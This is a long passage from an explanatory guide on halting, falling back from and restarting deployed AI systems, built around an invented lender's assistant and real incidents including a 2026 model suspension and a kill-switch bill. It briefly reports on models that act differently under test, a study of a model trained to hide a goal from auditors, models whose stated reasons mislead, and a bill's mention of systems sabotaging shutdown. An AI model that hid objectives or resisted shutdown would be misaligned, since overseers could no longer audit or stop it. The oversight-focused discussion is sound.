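A system may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed the software in its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road, without looking at the code. The lender's morning test has a similar weakness, since a model might respond differently to obviously invented customers. The sample of real messages avoids this problem if the lender chooses the messages after the assistant has sent them.

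Finding the cause is a bigger problem for a buyer. When the error rate rises, the lender can check whether its own data feed contained the right balances. If it did, the fault lies with the vendor or further up the supply chain, but the lender can't tell which. Asking the model to explain itself won't settle this, because Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often didn't match their decisions.

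In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which protects trade secrets and lets different auditors apply the same test to different systems. An auditor would get more access only if the question required it. For example, to find out whether a lender's scoring model rejects too many people born abroad, an auditor needs the scores and the applicants' details, but not the model's weights.

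*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) supports Casper's side in cases where somebody has hidden the behaviour. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. One exercise with four teams is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that some faults are very hard to see from outside.

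These objections matter most to an auditor who has to vouch for a powerful model in every use. The lender only needs to know whether the assistant is currently misinforming its customers, and it can check the assistant's answers against its records of what each customer owes, which the model developer doesn't have. Access to the model's internals wouldn't necessarily help, as the Knight Capital case showed.

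### Enough to halt, but not enough to certify

The lender needs much less evidence to pause the assistant than to declare it safe. Six errors among 200 messages happen on 1.6% of normal days, so they don't prove that anything has changed. But a short pause does little harm if the alarm is false, and the lender can use the time to check another 200 messages. Michigan's committee paused the sepsis alerts based on nurses' reports, and the EU's AI Act requires similarly little evidence to suspend a high-risk system.

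To certify the assistant as safe, the lender would have to show that serious failures are unlikely, even in cases it has never tested. Suppose the assistant threatens a customer with prison once in every 100,000 messages, or about once every ten days. The lender would have to read about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such threat, which would take more than four years at 200 messages a day. It could search all the messages for the word "prison", but only if someone had already thought of that failure.

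By the same arithmetic, if the lender checks 6,000 messages in a month and finds no threats, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one message in 2,000 contains one. At 10,000 messages a day, that still allows for almost five threats a day. This holds only if the month's customers were typical and nobody changed the model during the month.

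## Deciding in advance who halts the system, and on what signs

Suppose that by 11 a.m. the lender's two checkers have found six errors among 200 messages. The head of collections is on a train, and the assistant is sending about 17 messages a minute. If the lender hasn't decided who can halt the assistant, the checkers will probably email their manager and wait. Duffus and May argue that a company has to establish the authority to stop a system before an incident, because it can't do so during one.

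### One person or a committee

A single named person can act at once and can't assume a colleague will halt the system. Duffus and May think this matters more for AI than for older tools, since a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern. But one person can be ill or mistaken, or give in to a superior who promised the board savings.

A committee knows more than one person and is harder to pressure. It can sometimes act quickly enough, too. Michigan's clinical AI committee ordered the pause of the sepsis alerts, though its chair studied such models himself, and most companies have nobody with that background. The lender can let one person order a pause but require input from several offices before withdrawing the assistant.

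### Inside or outside the department

The head of collections knows best what a pause costs, but she also has targets to meet. Firms that trade by algorithm have the same difficulty with their traders. British rules, which came from EU law, address this by requiring two parties to monitor each algorithm in real time. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, these are the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. A further rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Role of the compliance function*, covers the firm's "kill functionality", which cancels its outstanding orders. Compliance staff must at all times be able to contact whoever can use it, or have direct access to it themselves.

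Adobe's governance committee is also independent of the product team, but the trading rules go further by connecting the independent staff to the switch.

The lender's head of risk, as an outsider, would lose little by stopping the assistant and so might stop it too readily. Two people watching the same system may also each expect the other to act. The lender can reduce that danger by letting either order a pause without the other's consent.

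### Nights, weekends and holidays

Deputies need full power to pause the system themselves, because their manager may be unreachable. The lender should attach that power to a post that somebody always fills, such as the IT duty manager. The trading rules require firms to test periodically whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A lender could test this with one unannounced phone call a month.

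Each extra person with access to the switch could also use it by mistake or out of malice. The same trading rules require firms to limit how many people have critical access to their systems and to monitor how they use it. The lender can satisfy both aims by letting many people demand a pause but only a few carry it out.

### Letting many people pause and few restart

The offshore oil industry works on a similar principle. American regulators changed the rules for offshore work after the 2010 blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Under the new rules, described in the US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), anyone who sees an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage is both allowed and required to stop the work. Work may resume only when a designated person, who holds the "Ultimate Work Authority", determines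 that the danger has passed. The board considered the new rules on worker participation a marked improvement but still inadequate.

This arrangement makes sense for the lender because a mistaken restart does more harm than a needless pause. A pause delays messages for an hour or two and somebody else can soon correct it, while a mistaken restart sends customers more wrong balances from a system the lender already suspected.

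Permission to stop may not change much by itself, though. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), one researcher spent three months at a water company and rode along with six repair crews. The crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days he observed, usually by handing it to a crew with better tools or more people. They regarded this as ordinary work, not as a safety decision, and nobody made them justify it.

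By contrast, the researcher saw the company's safety checklists lead to only one stop, at a job inside a railway corridor that needed a rail observer. Crews thought nobody could meet some items on the lists, so passing the job on would have achieved nothing.

This example suggests that the lender's employees will be more willing to stop the assistant if somebody can take over the urgent messages and nobody demands proof. But it comes from only one company, and a repair crew can hand over a burst pipe more easily than a phone agent can hand over 1,000 messages an hour.

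### Protecting people who stop in good faith

Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, reports that workers with the right to stop a job often don't use it because they fear being punished or ostracised. Some also hold back because they know another department will have to make up the lost production. An expert quoted by SHRM, an association for personnel managers, concludes that the right must come with "immunity from all negative repercussions".

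A promise not to punish anyone for a pause they honestly thought necessary, even if nothing was wrong, is easier to defend than complete immunity, which would also protect an employee who pauses the assistant to annoy a manager. The lender should also leave paused hours out of the head of collections' targets, so that false alarms don't count against her.

Havinga and colleagues note that policies giving workers the right to stop unsafe work often also oblige them to stop it, so the employer can blame them after an accident. If the lender blames a phone agent for not reporting two odd balances, her colleagues will learn to report everything.

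### The objection to a red button

Planning for a halt could distract a company from preventing faults. In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski, a policy adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, objects to what he calls a "big red button" mentality. He regards a kill switch as a last resort, and wants companies to give an AI agent only the access it needs and boards to approve what each agent may decide.

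Two consultants told American Banker something similar. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, wants controls that prevent an AI system from ever accessing the wrong data. Sultan Meghji calls a kill switch "the smoke alarm, not the fire code". He says that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments or collections, without a fallback, is itself an incident. He recommends slowing or constraining the system before stopping it completely.

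Preventing errors usually saves more than halting the system after they appear. The lender could ask the vendor to have an ordinary program insert the balance into each message, so that the model never writes the number. But a buyer can't prevent a model change that nobody tells it about, so it needs a plan for halting the system more than a company that controls its own model does. A two-hour pause also shouldn't be a last resort, as a withdrawal should, because people who think of a pause that way will wait until they are sure something is wrong.

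### The lender's authority table

In an ISACA blog post, Tamim Ahmed writes that a company should be able to say quickly who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast. The lender's answers on who and how fast could fit on one page. The lender is invented, including its posts and times.

| Decision | Who may order it | Within what time | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
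| Restrict: 200 messages an hour, or human approval | Head of collections, her deputy or the IT duty manager | In force 10 minutes after the order | Phone staff at once, the vendor the same day |
| Pause for up to one working day | The same three. Anyone in collections, complaints or IT may demand a pause from the duty manager, who must order it without asking for proof | Order within 5 minutes of the demand, last message within 15 minutes of the order | Head of collections and the vendor at once; head of risk, legal and the data protection officer within an hour |
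| Extend the pause | Head of collections or head of risk, each alone | Before the first day ends | Chief executive, procurement |
| Restart | Head of risk, in writing, after hearing the head of collections | No deadline, but a review every working day | Everyone who heard about the pause |
| Withdraw | Chief executive, after hearing collections, risk, IT, legal and procurement | A decision within 30 days of the pause | The board, the vendor, the staff and the data protection officer |

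The 15-minute limit works only if the vendor has agreed to it in the contract, and the 30 days match the point at which the lender may leave the contract without paying for the remaining term. Legal needs to hear within the hour because somebody has to decide whether to inform a regulator or the affected customers. The data protection officer can't order a pause under this arrangement, but the head of collections must answer the officer's advice in writing.

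The restart rule is the one the head of collections is most likely to resent, because her backlog grows while a colleague whose own work isn't held up considers the evidence. The daily review lets her argue her case, and if she and the head of risk still disagree after two days, the chief executive should decide. In a company with 20 employees, one person may fill three of these posts, so the company could settle for a simpler rule that nobody restarts the system alone.

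### What should set off a halt

Some signs are clear enough to stop the assistant without waiting for a person. The trading rules, for example, require an algorithm to shut off automatically after it has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Suppose the lender runs a program that checks the balance in every message. At the normal error rate, it would find at most about 10 wrong balances an hour. The lender could set it to stop the assistant if it finds 25 within one clock hour. Chance alone would trigger a stop less than once in five years. If a silent change raised the number to 50 an hour from the start of the day, the assistant would stop after about half an hour.

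An automatic trigger will stop an assistant even when the warning sign has a harmless explanation. If the accounts department posts a batch of payments at noon, thousands of balances that were correct that morning may look wrong, and the program will stop an assistant that is working properly. Automatic triggers therefore suit signs that a program can measure reliably and pauses that are easy to undo. They would be a poor way to decide on a withdrawal.

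Weaker signs should require a named person to decide what to do. For example, if the checkers find six errors among 200 messages, the head of collections or her deputy could have 15 minutes to decide whether to pause the system, restrict it or leave it running, and would have to write down the reason.

Experience in aviation suggests that people will often ignore such a rule. Airlines tell pilots to break off a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots break off only about 3% of those. *Going Around* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that pilots consider the criteria unrealistic and that managers are often unaware of the problem.

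Most of those 388 landings presumably ended well, so the pilots would have learned that the rule was too strict. The lender's staff could lose respect for its alarm in the same way. The people who have to obey the alarm should therefore help set its level, and the head of risk should see a monthly list of overridden alarms. The lender can also have the assistant stop automatically if nobody has decided after 15 minutes, so that a manager who is afraid to order a pause doesn't have to.

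No list of triggers covers every case. A phone agent might hear three customers in a row mention a repayment plan that doesn't exist, or a journalist might ring about a message the lender has never seen. The lender has to rely on judgement in such cases, so its table lets employees demand a pause without citing a trigger. Havinga and colleagues found that written procedures prompted crews to consider stopping, but that the crews then did what they thought best for the job.

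### What to do when the alarm sounds

The daily check can't tell the deputy for certain whether something is wrong. Suppose a fault that raises the error rate to 5% begins on 1% of days. In 1,000 days there would be 10 faulty ones, and the alarm would sound on about 9 of them. It would also sound on about 16 of the 990 normal days. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore:

(0.01 × 0.938) ÷ (0.01 × 0.938 + 0.99 × 0.016) ≈ 0.37

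Nearly two in three alarms would be false. Whether to pause anyway depends on the costs. All the figures in this calculation are invented. If the assistant runs for another ten working hours with the fault, it sends 400 more wrong messages than usual. Each costs $50 in corrections, complaints and refunded charges, for a total of $20,000. Since the fault is 37% likely, the expected cost of carrying on is about $7,400. A pause of the same length costs $5,000 in overtime and delayed messages, after allowing for the ordinary errors it prevents, so pausing is cheaper even though the alarm is probably false.

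As a rule, the lender should prefer a pause to carrying on when:

chance of a fault × cost of the fault > cost of the pause

If a fault would cost $20,000 and a pause costs $5,000, pausing is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 25%. Pausing is harder to justify if it gets more expensive or faults get rarer.

| Situation | Carry on | Restrict to 200 messages an hour | Pause for ten hours |
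|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $7,400 | $5,500 | **$5,000** |
| End of the month, when a pause costs $10,000 | $7,400 | **$3,500** | $10,000 |
| Ordinary day, but faults begin on only one day in 200 | **$4,600** | $4,900 | $5,000 |

At the end of the month, many customers will face a charge if they don't hear from the lender by the next day, so a pause costs more than it is expected to save. Restricting the system costs the least because some messages are much more urgent than others. Under the table's assumptions, the 2,000 most urgent messages account for $8,000 of the $10,000 cost of delay. If the lender sends those and holds the rest, the delay costs $2,000, and the smaller number of wrong messages adds about $1,500. On an ordinary day, all messages are assumed to be equally urgent, so holding back four fifths of them costs four fifths as much as a pause and still lets some errors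 through.

The lender also has a cheaper option than any in the first row. It can pause the assistant for two hours, at a cost of $1,000, while the checkers go through another 200 of that morning's messages. If they again find six or more errors, the chance of a fault rises to about 97%, and the pause continues. If they find fewer, the chance falls to about 4%, and the lender can restart the assistant. This option costs about $2,800 on average, including the cost of faults that the second check would miss.

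The lender can't be sure how often faults begin, and 1% of days may be too high an estimate. The study of 189 hosted models suggests roughly one change per model every 20 months, and many changes do no harm. If faults began that rarely, only about 9% of alarms would signal a real fault. A two-hour pause would then cost about $1,500, slightly less than the $1,800 or so for carrying on, but a ten-hour pause would be a waste. The lender's own data feed can also cause faults, which would make them more frequent than the study suggests.

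The $50 is the most questionable figure because it covers only what a wrong message costs the lender. Some customers will pay too much without ever noticing, and if the lender counted their losses as well, it would pause the system more often. The lender also can't use such a calculation to avoid a legal duty, such as suspending a high-risk system when the AI Act requires it.

### DPD's chatbot

In January 2024 the parcel company DPD turned off the AI part of its customer service chatbot after it swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, who had been trying to find a parcel. He also got the chatbot to write a poem about how bad the company was. HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* shows that he posted the conversation on X on 18 January. One post about it had 800,000 views within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

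DPD told the BBC that the error had followed a system update "yesterday" and that it had "immediately disabled" the AI element. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) dates the incident to 19 January, so the halt probably came within about a day of the update. DPD didn't say whether "immediately" meant after the update, after its own staff noticed or after the post had spread. It didn't name the person who gave the order or the supplier of the AI, if there was one, and it didn't respond to questions from Fortune (2024).

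The fault was also unusually easy to see, because people are more likely to share a chatbot's poem insulting its owner than a wrong balance of £212.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision about its AI in 2025 without halting the AI. Its voice bot, which sorts incoming calls, went live in June, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs.

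According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank had claimed that the bot was reducing calls. Union members saw calls increasing, while managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The bank would not share its call figures, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

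The bank reversed its decision before the next hearing, due on 25 August. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reported the reversal on 21 August, after a three-week review. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised to the employees.

The bank kept using the bot but stopped removing the people who could do the work without it. The people answering the phones had the evidence within weeks, but it took a union and a tribunal case before the bank acted on it. The bank didn't say in its statement who made either decision or how many calls there were, so outsiders can't tell whether the bot worked badly or the bank expected too much of it.

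### McDonald's and the drive-through

McDonald's took much longer to stop, and it is the only one of the three companies for which the public record names the executive who announced the decision. It began testing automated order-taking at about ten Chicago restaurants in 2021. *McDonald's tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area* (Ruggless, 2021) reports that the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, put the system's accuracy at about 85%. Employees kept stepping in whenever the system hesitated, so the company trained them to "keep your hands off the steering wheel". That was a reasonable way to find out what the system could do alone, but it also taught the people closest to the errors not to intervene.

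Later that year, McDonald's sold IBM the unit that had developed the technology and continued the test as IBM's customer. Restaurant Dive reported that analysts at the investment firm BTIG found accuracy in the low 80% range at 24 Illinois restaurants in 2022. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before a wider launch.

Two years later, in June 2024, Mason Smoot, McDonald's chief restaurant officer for the United States, emailed franchisees that the test would end. The email gave the more than 100 restaurants involved until 26 July to shut the system off, according to *McDonald's is ending its drive-thru AI test* by Restaurant Business, which obtained the message. Smoot mentioned "a thoughtful review" but gave no reason for the decision. Customers had complained and posted videos of absurd orders, but McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test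 run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. IBM maintained that its technology was fast and accurate.

Keeping the test running for two years below target wasn't necessarily a failure to act. Tests are meant to show whether a product can improve, a wrong order of chicken nuggets does little harm, and nobody has published the accuracy for 2023 or 2024. It is also unclear whether a restaurant could have switched the system off by itself. McDonald's withdrew IBM's product, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that the company was testing a new voice assistant, built with Google, in five restaurants in June 2026.

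In all three companies, people could still do the work, which makes it much easier to order a halt. DPD's customers could reach a human operator by phone or WhatsApp, the bank still had the 45 employees, and McDonald's crews still knew how to take customers' orders.

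## Working without the system, and deciding whether it returns

The lender will have staff who can do the assistant's work only if it plans to have them. Suppose it moved all its letter-writers to other jobs when it bought the assistant. The head of collections still has the authority to order a pause, but she knows that 10,000 customers a day would then hear nothing, and that some would be charged for missing a payment they had meant to make. So she will want to be nearly certain of a fault before she does so.

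In the earlier example, a ten-hour pause at the end of the month costs $10,000 and leaving a fault running for the same time costs $20,000, so pausing is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 50%. After an alarm at six errors, that chance is about 37%, so she would leave the assistant on. If having employees write the most urgent messages by hand cuts the cost of the pause to $5,000, including their time, the break-even point drops to 25% and the same alarm justifies a pause. Restricting the assistant would cost even less, but that is possible only while the assistant is still available.

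### Five fallbacks

| Fallback | What it could cover at the lender | What the lender needs beforehand | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 1,600 of 10,000 messages a day | Trained people, access to the accounts, a ranking of cases | Too few people, or people who have forgotten how |
| Simple rules | Routine reminders | Approved templates and a program that fills in the balance | Can't answer a question or handle an unusual case |
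| An older model | Everything, if the vendor still offers it | A tested earlier version | The developer has retired it, or it has the same fault |
| Another vendor | Everything, once connected | A contract, a data connection, test results | It runs on the same model |
| Suspending the service | Nothing | A notice to customers, a freeze on charges | Deadlines pass while customers wait |

A template with a balance filled in by an ordinary program is dull, but it won't contain an invented repayment plan. If the lender's data feed caused the fault, however, the template and any other fallback that uses the feed will repeat the wrong balances. Someone should check a few balances against the accounts before switching.

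Suspending the service suits the lender better than it would suit most companies. Unlike a hospital or a payroll department, the lender can move many of its deadlines. Many of its messages are urgent only because it will charge a late fee the next day, so they can wait if it waives late fees for the length of the halt.

### 1,600 messages out of 10,000

The lender finds 20 employees who can each write 80 messages a day. Together they cover 1,600, or 16% of the normal volume, and 8,400 customers hear nothing. Without a ranking, the employees would probably start at the top of whatever list they had. The lender therefore needs to decide beforehand who comes first. With invented numbers, its ranking could be:

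| Priority | Kind of message | Number a day | During a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer faces a charge or legal step by the next day | 600 | Employees write it |
| 2 | The customer disputes a balance or asks for help | 500 | Employees write it |
| 3 | Confirmation of an agreed repayment plan | 400 | Employees write it |
| 4 | First reminder of a missed payment | 3,500 | Template |
| 5 | Repeat reminder | 5,000 | Waits |

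The first three groups total 1,500 messages, which leaves room for 100 unexpected ones. Half of all messages still wait, but they are the ones whose delay will matter least to customers.

The ranking is useless if only the vendor's product records which customers have replied. The lender should export that information every night to a file it can open without the vendor.

The figure of 80 messages a day also assumes that staff are in practice. Suppose that a year after the purchase, eight of the 20 can still write 80, while the other 12, who have changed jobs or joined since, manage 40. Capacity falls to 8 × 80 + 12 × 40 = 1,120, which no longer covers the three urgent groups. To stay in practice, each of the 20 could write messages by hand one day a month, which would take about 5% of their working time and somewhat reduce the savings that justified the assistant. Between halts they would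 probably answer the phones, so a halt would take people off the phones just as confused customers began to call.

If the assistant may be faulty but is still available, the 20 employees can handle more messages by checking the assistant's than by writing their own. Seventeen of them could check all 1,000 messages an hour. But if they missed half the errors, 250 customers would still get a wrong message on a day with a 5% error rate. Checking also wouldn't help if somebody else had turned the model off.

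### Two vendors, one model

A second vendor gives much less protection if it rents the same model as the first. Suppose each vendor's product is down on 1% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both are down on one day in 10,000. If half of each vendor's outage days come from a model they share, both are down on about one day in 200, which is 50 times as often. Products from different developers can also fail on the same day, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did when they all stopped responding on 3 September 2026.

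The lender can ask each vendor which model it uses and what it would switch to if that model disappeared. *Total Recall*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, recommends recording which models each product contains and whether the vendor has tested its own fallback. Otherwise the vendor and its intended replacement may both switch to the same second model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

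In June 2026, thousands of companies had a chance to test their fallbacks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse.

Three days later, on a Friday, the US government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not comply at that point. At 5:21 p.m. it received a formal export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern,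 but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Every customer lost access because the order took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Users could no longer reach Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., which was 4 a.m. on Saturday in Paris.

Programs that called Fable 5 got error messages. New sessions in Anthropic's own products fell back to the user's default model or to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces. Companies that had bought the model through another company also lost access. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos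 5 Access* (2026).

Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 08:25 UTC on Saturday that those requests were failing. Users had lost access more than six hours earlier. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident "resolved" on Monday, although the model did not return for another two weeks. A buyer that relied on the status page would have restarted its work and got the same errors.

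### Trouble with the substitute

Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement, but it was not always available. A status log copied by IsDown (2026) records higher error rates on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after Anthropic posted the suspension. Anthropic reported a fault of nearly an hour on 20 June (*Opus 4.8 errors*, 2026) and another on 22 June that took almost two hours to fix (*Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026). The Next Web reported errors across several Claude models the next day (*Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week*, 2026).

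In its notices, Anthropic does not attribute Opus 4.8's errors to the extra traffic from Fable 5's users, and the model had also had errors in the days before the suspension. Whatever the cause, a company whose fallback came from the same developer was exposed to such errors.

Anthropic also retired two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on Monday 15 June, three days into the suspension. It had set that date long before. A company whose emergency plan was to switch to one of them would have lost its replacement that day.

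### How customers reacted

On 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to ask the government to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies with access had been using it to find weaknesses in software and test their defences. She also warned that a blunt restriction could push workarounds "into less transparent channels". At a company like the lender, that would mean employees pasting customers' details into any chatbot that still worked.

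Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers. Forrester thought the damage to large companies was probably small, because Fable 5 was three days old and few had built it into anything important. Both can be right, because the executives who wrote to the government had lost a promising tool, but hardly any of them would have had a business process stop. A government ban on a model that companies had relied on for a year would have stopped far more work.

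Access came back in stages. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but only on Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there "as quickly as possible". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

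### What came back was a different product

Companies that use Fable 5 to write software had a particular reason to test it again. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. It blocks the reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, so a company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days could now receive some answers from another model.

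The replacement model needs testing too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a customer guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to check whether their own policies, promises to customers, data rules or validation procedures require a review before they move work to another model. It also recommends looking for indirect connections, such as an alias in the settings that always points to the newest model, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it.

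Switching models can change the data terms. In GitHub's product, using Fable 5 meant letting Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, while the other Claude models ran without this storage. A company that switched to Opus 4.8 and later returned to Fable 5 therefore accepted the storage again, perhaps without asking its data protection officer.

Some companies may never have returned. Cosmic, which sells a system for managing website content, had automatically moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after 1 July unless the customer switched them back. Automatic switching kept the agents working, but customers who didn't check were left with a model they hadn't chosen.

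The companies that lost Fable 5 hadn't found a fault in it, and they couldn't have kept it running. Vendors' contracts usually allow this kind of suspension and many others. Forrester adds that the law may forbid a vendor to give notice. It advises against simply switching to a European or Chinese model, because another government could restrict that one. It does suggest exploring foreign suppliers as backups and running some models locally, where no supplier can switch them off. Twenty people can write the lender's most urgent messages by hand, so running its own model would probably cost more than it is worth.

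### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers want to replace June's improvisation with a procedure. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In August, Lieu argued that the government had used a blunt trade instrument with no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The lender and its vendor would both fall far below these thresholds.

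After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Such incidents include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

For buyers, the most useful idea in the bill is a graduated response. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, milder measures such as slowing a system or disabling one capability, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A company under an order would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", which might not be before the system stops.

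Only the company that receives the order can appeal, not its customers. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force during the appeal. The lender could wait a week to learn whether the model behind its assistant might return early, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting a system after that.

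The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the June suspension and the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied to either. In June the government was worried about people getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had reported that the model sabotaged a shutdown, escaped control or caused damage on that scale. The break-in began during a test with an unreleased model. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The government might still argue that the agents had left the test when they broke into another company.

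In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal agency to write standards for controlling AI agents. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr proposed the other, the AI Emergency Button Act.

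Gartner's *First Take* warns that if the government orders a model offline, any agent connected only to that model will break at once. It advises companies to put their own software between their systems and the model so they can send the work to another model. A company that calls a hosted model directly can do this, but one that buys a finished product has to persuade its vendor to do it. The buyer then has to test the alternative in the vendor's product, because a different model can produce different messages from the same instructions.

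### Whether the cause is known

A buyer sometimes can't control whether a system becomes available again, but it always decides whether to resume using it. Perez describes June's restoration as sequenced and conditional on evidence. Anthropic and the government reviewed the reported bypass, Anthropic built a safeguard against it, researchers at the US Department of Commerce tested the safeguard, and a few organisations got access before everybody else. These steps all concerned cyberattacks, so they would not have shown the lender whether its customers' balances were right.

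Suppose the lender has paused its assistant on the day of the silent change. A fault in the lender's own data feed is the easiest to deal with, because its engineers can find it, correct it and test the correction. If the fault lies upstream, the lender needs more from the vendor than an assurance that the issue is resolved. It should ask what changed, when it changed, and which model version the assistant will use from now on.

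Often nobody finds the cause. The vendor may report that everything looks normal, and the assistant may write correct messages again in the test account. Perhaps the developer changed something and then changed it back, and could do so again. If the lender required a cause before every restart, many pauses would become withdrawals. It is more practical to allow a restart without an explanation, but with fewer messages and more checking for several weeks. If the same fault returns and is still unexplained, the case for withdrawal is much stronger.

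### Testing the version that will run

The lender still has the 500 past cases it used before signing. It should run them again on the exact version that will write to customers, and add the messages that went wrong. Suppose it allows at most ten errors in the 500. At the normal 1% error rate, the assistant would fail this test about once in 75 attempts. At 5%, it would pass less than once in 1,000. But at 2%, double the normal rate, it would pass more than half the time, so passing doesn't prove that the error rate is back to normal.

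The lender should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone with a backlog might relax it to let the system pass, for example by accepting 12 errors instead of ten.

### A limited return

The next step is to let the assistant write to a few real customers. This table is for the case where the fault is still there and the assistant gets 5% of its messages wrong.

| Stage | Messages a day | Check | Wrong messages that reach customers |
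|---|---|---|---|
| Test account | None | 500 saved cases | None |
| First day | 1,000 | Employees approve each message | About 25, if they miss half the errors |
| Second day | 2,000 | Employees read a sample of 200 | About 100 |
| Third day onwards | 10,000 | Employees read a sample of 200 | About 500 a day |

Three employees can approve 1,000 messages in a day. With this fault, they would catch about 25 errors in those messages, compared with about five if the assistant were working properly, so the lender would probably notice the fault on the first day.

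The customers in the first stages should resemble the rest. If a manager starts with simple cases in the main language, where mistakes are rare, the trial may miss faults that affect other customers. In the earlier example, the error rate rose only in Polish, so a trial without Polish customers would have shown no problem until the third day.

Restarting the assistant could also send out messages that are out of date. Under the lender's ranking, 5,000 messages wait each day, so a three-day pause leaves 15,000, and many of those customers will have paid since. The lender should delete the queue and let the assistant write new messages from current balances, starting with the customers who have waited longest.

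### Who signs

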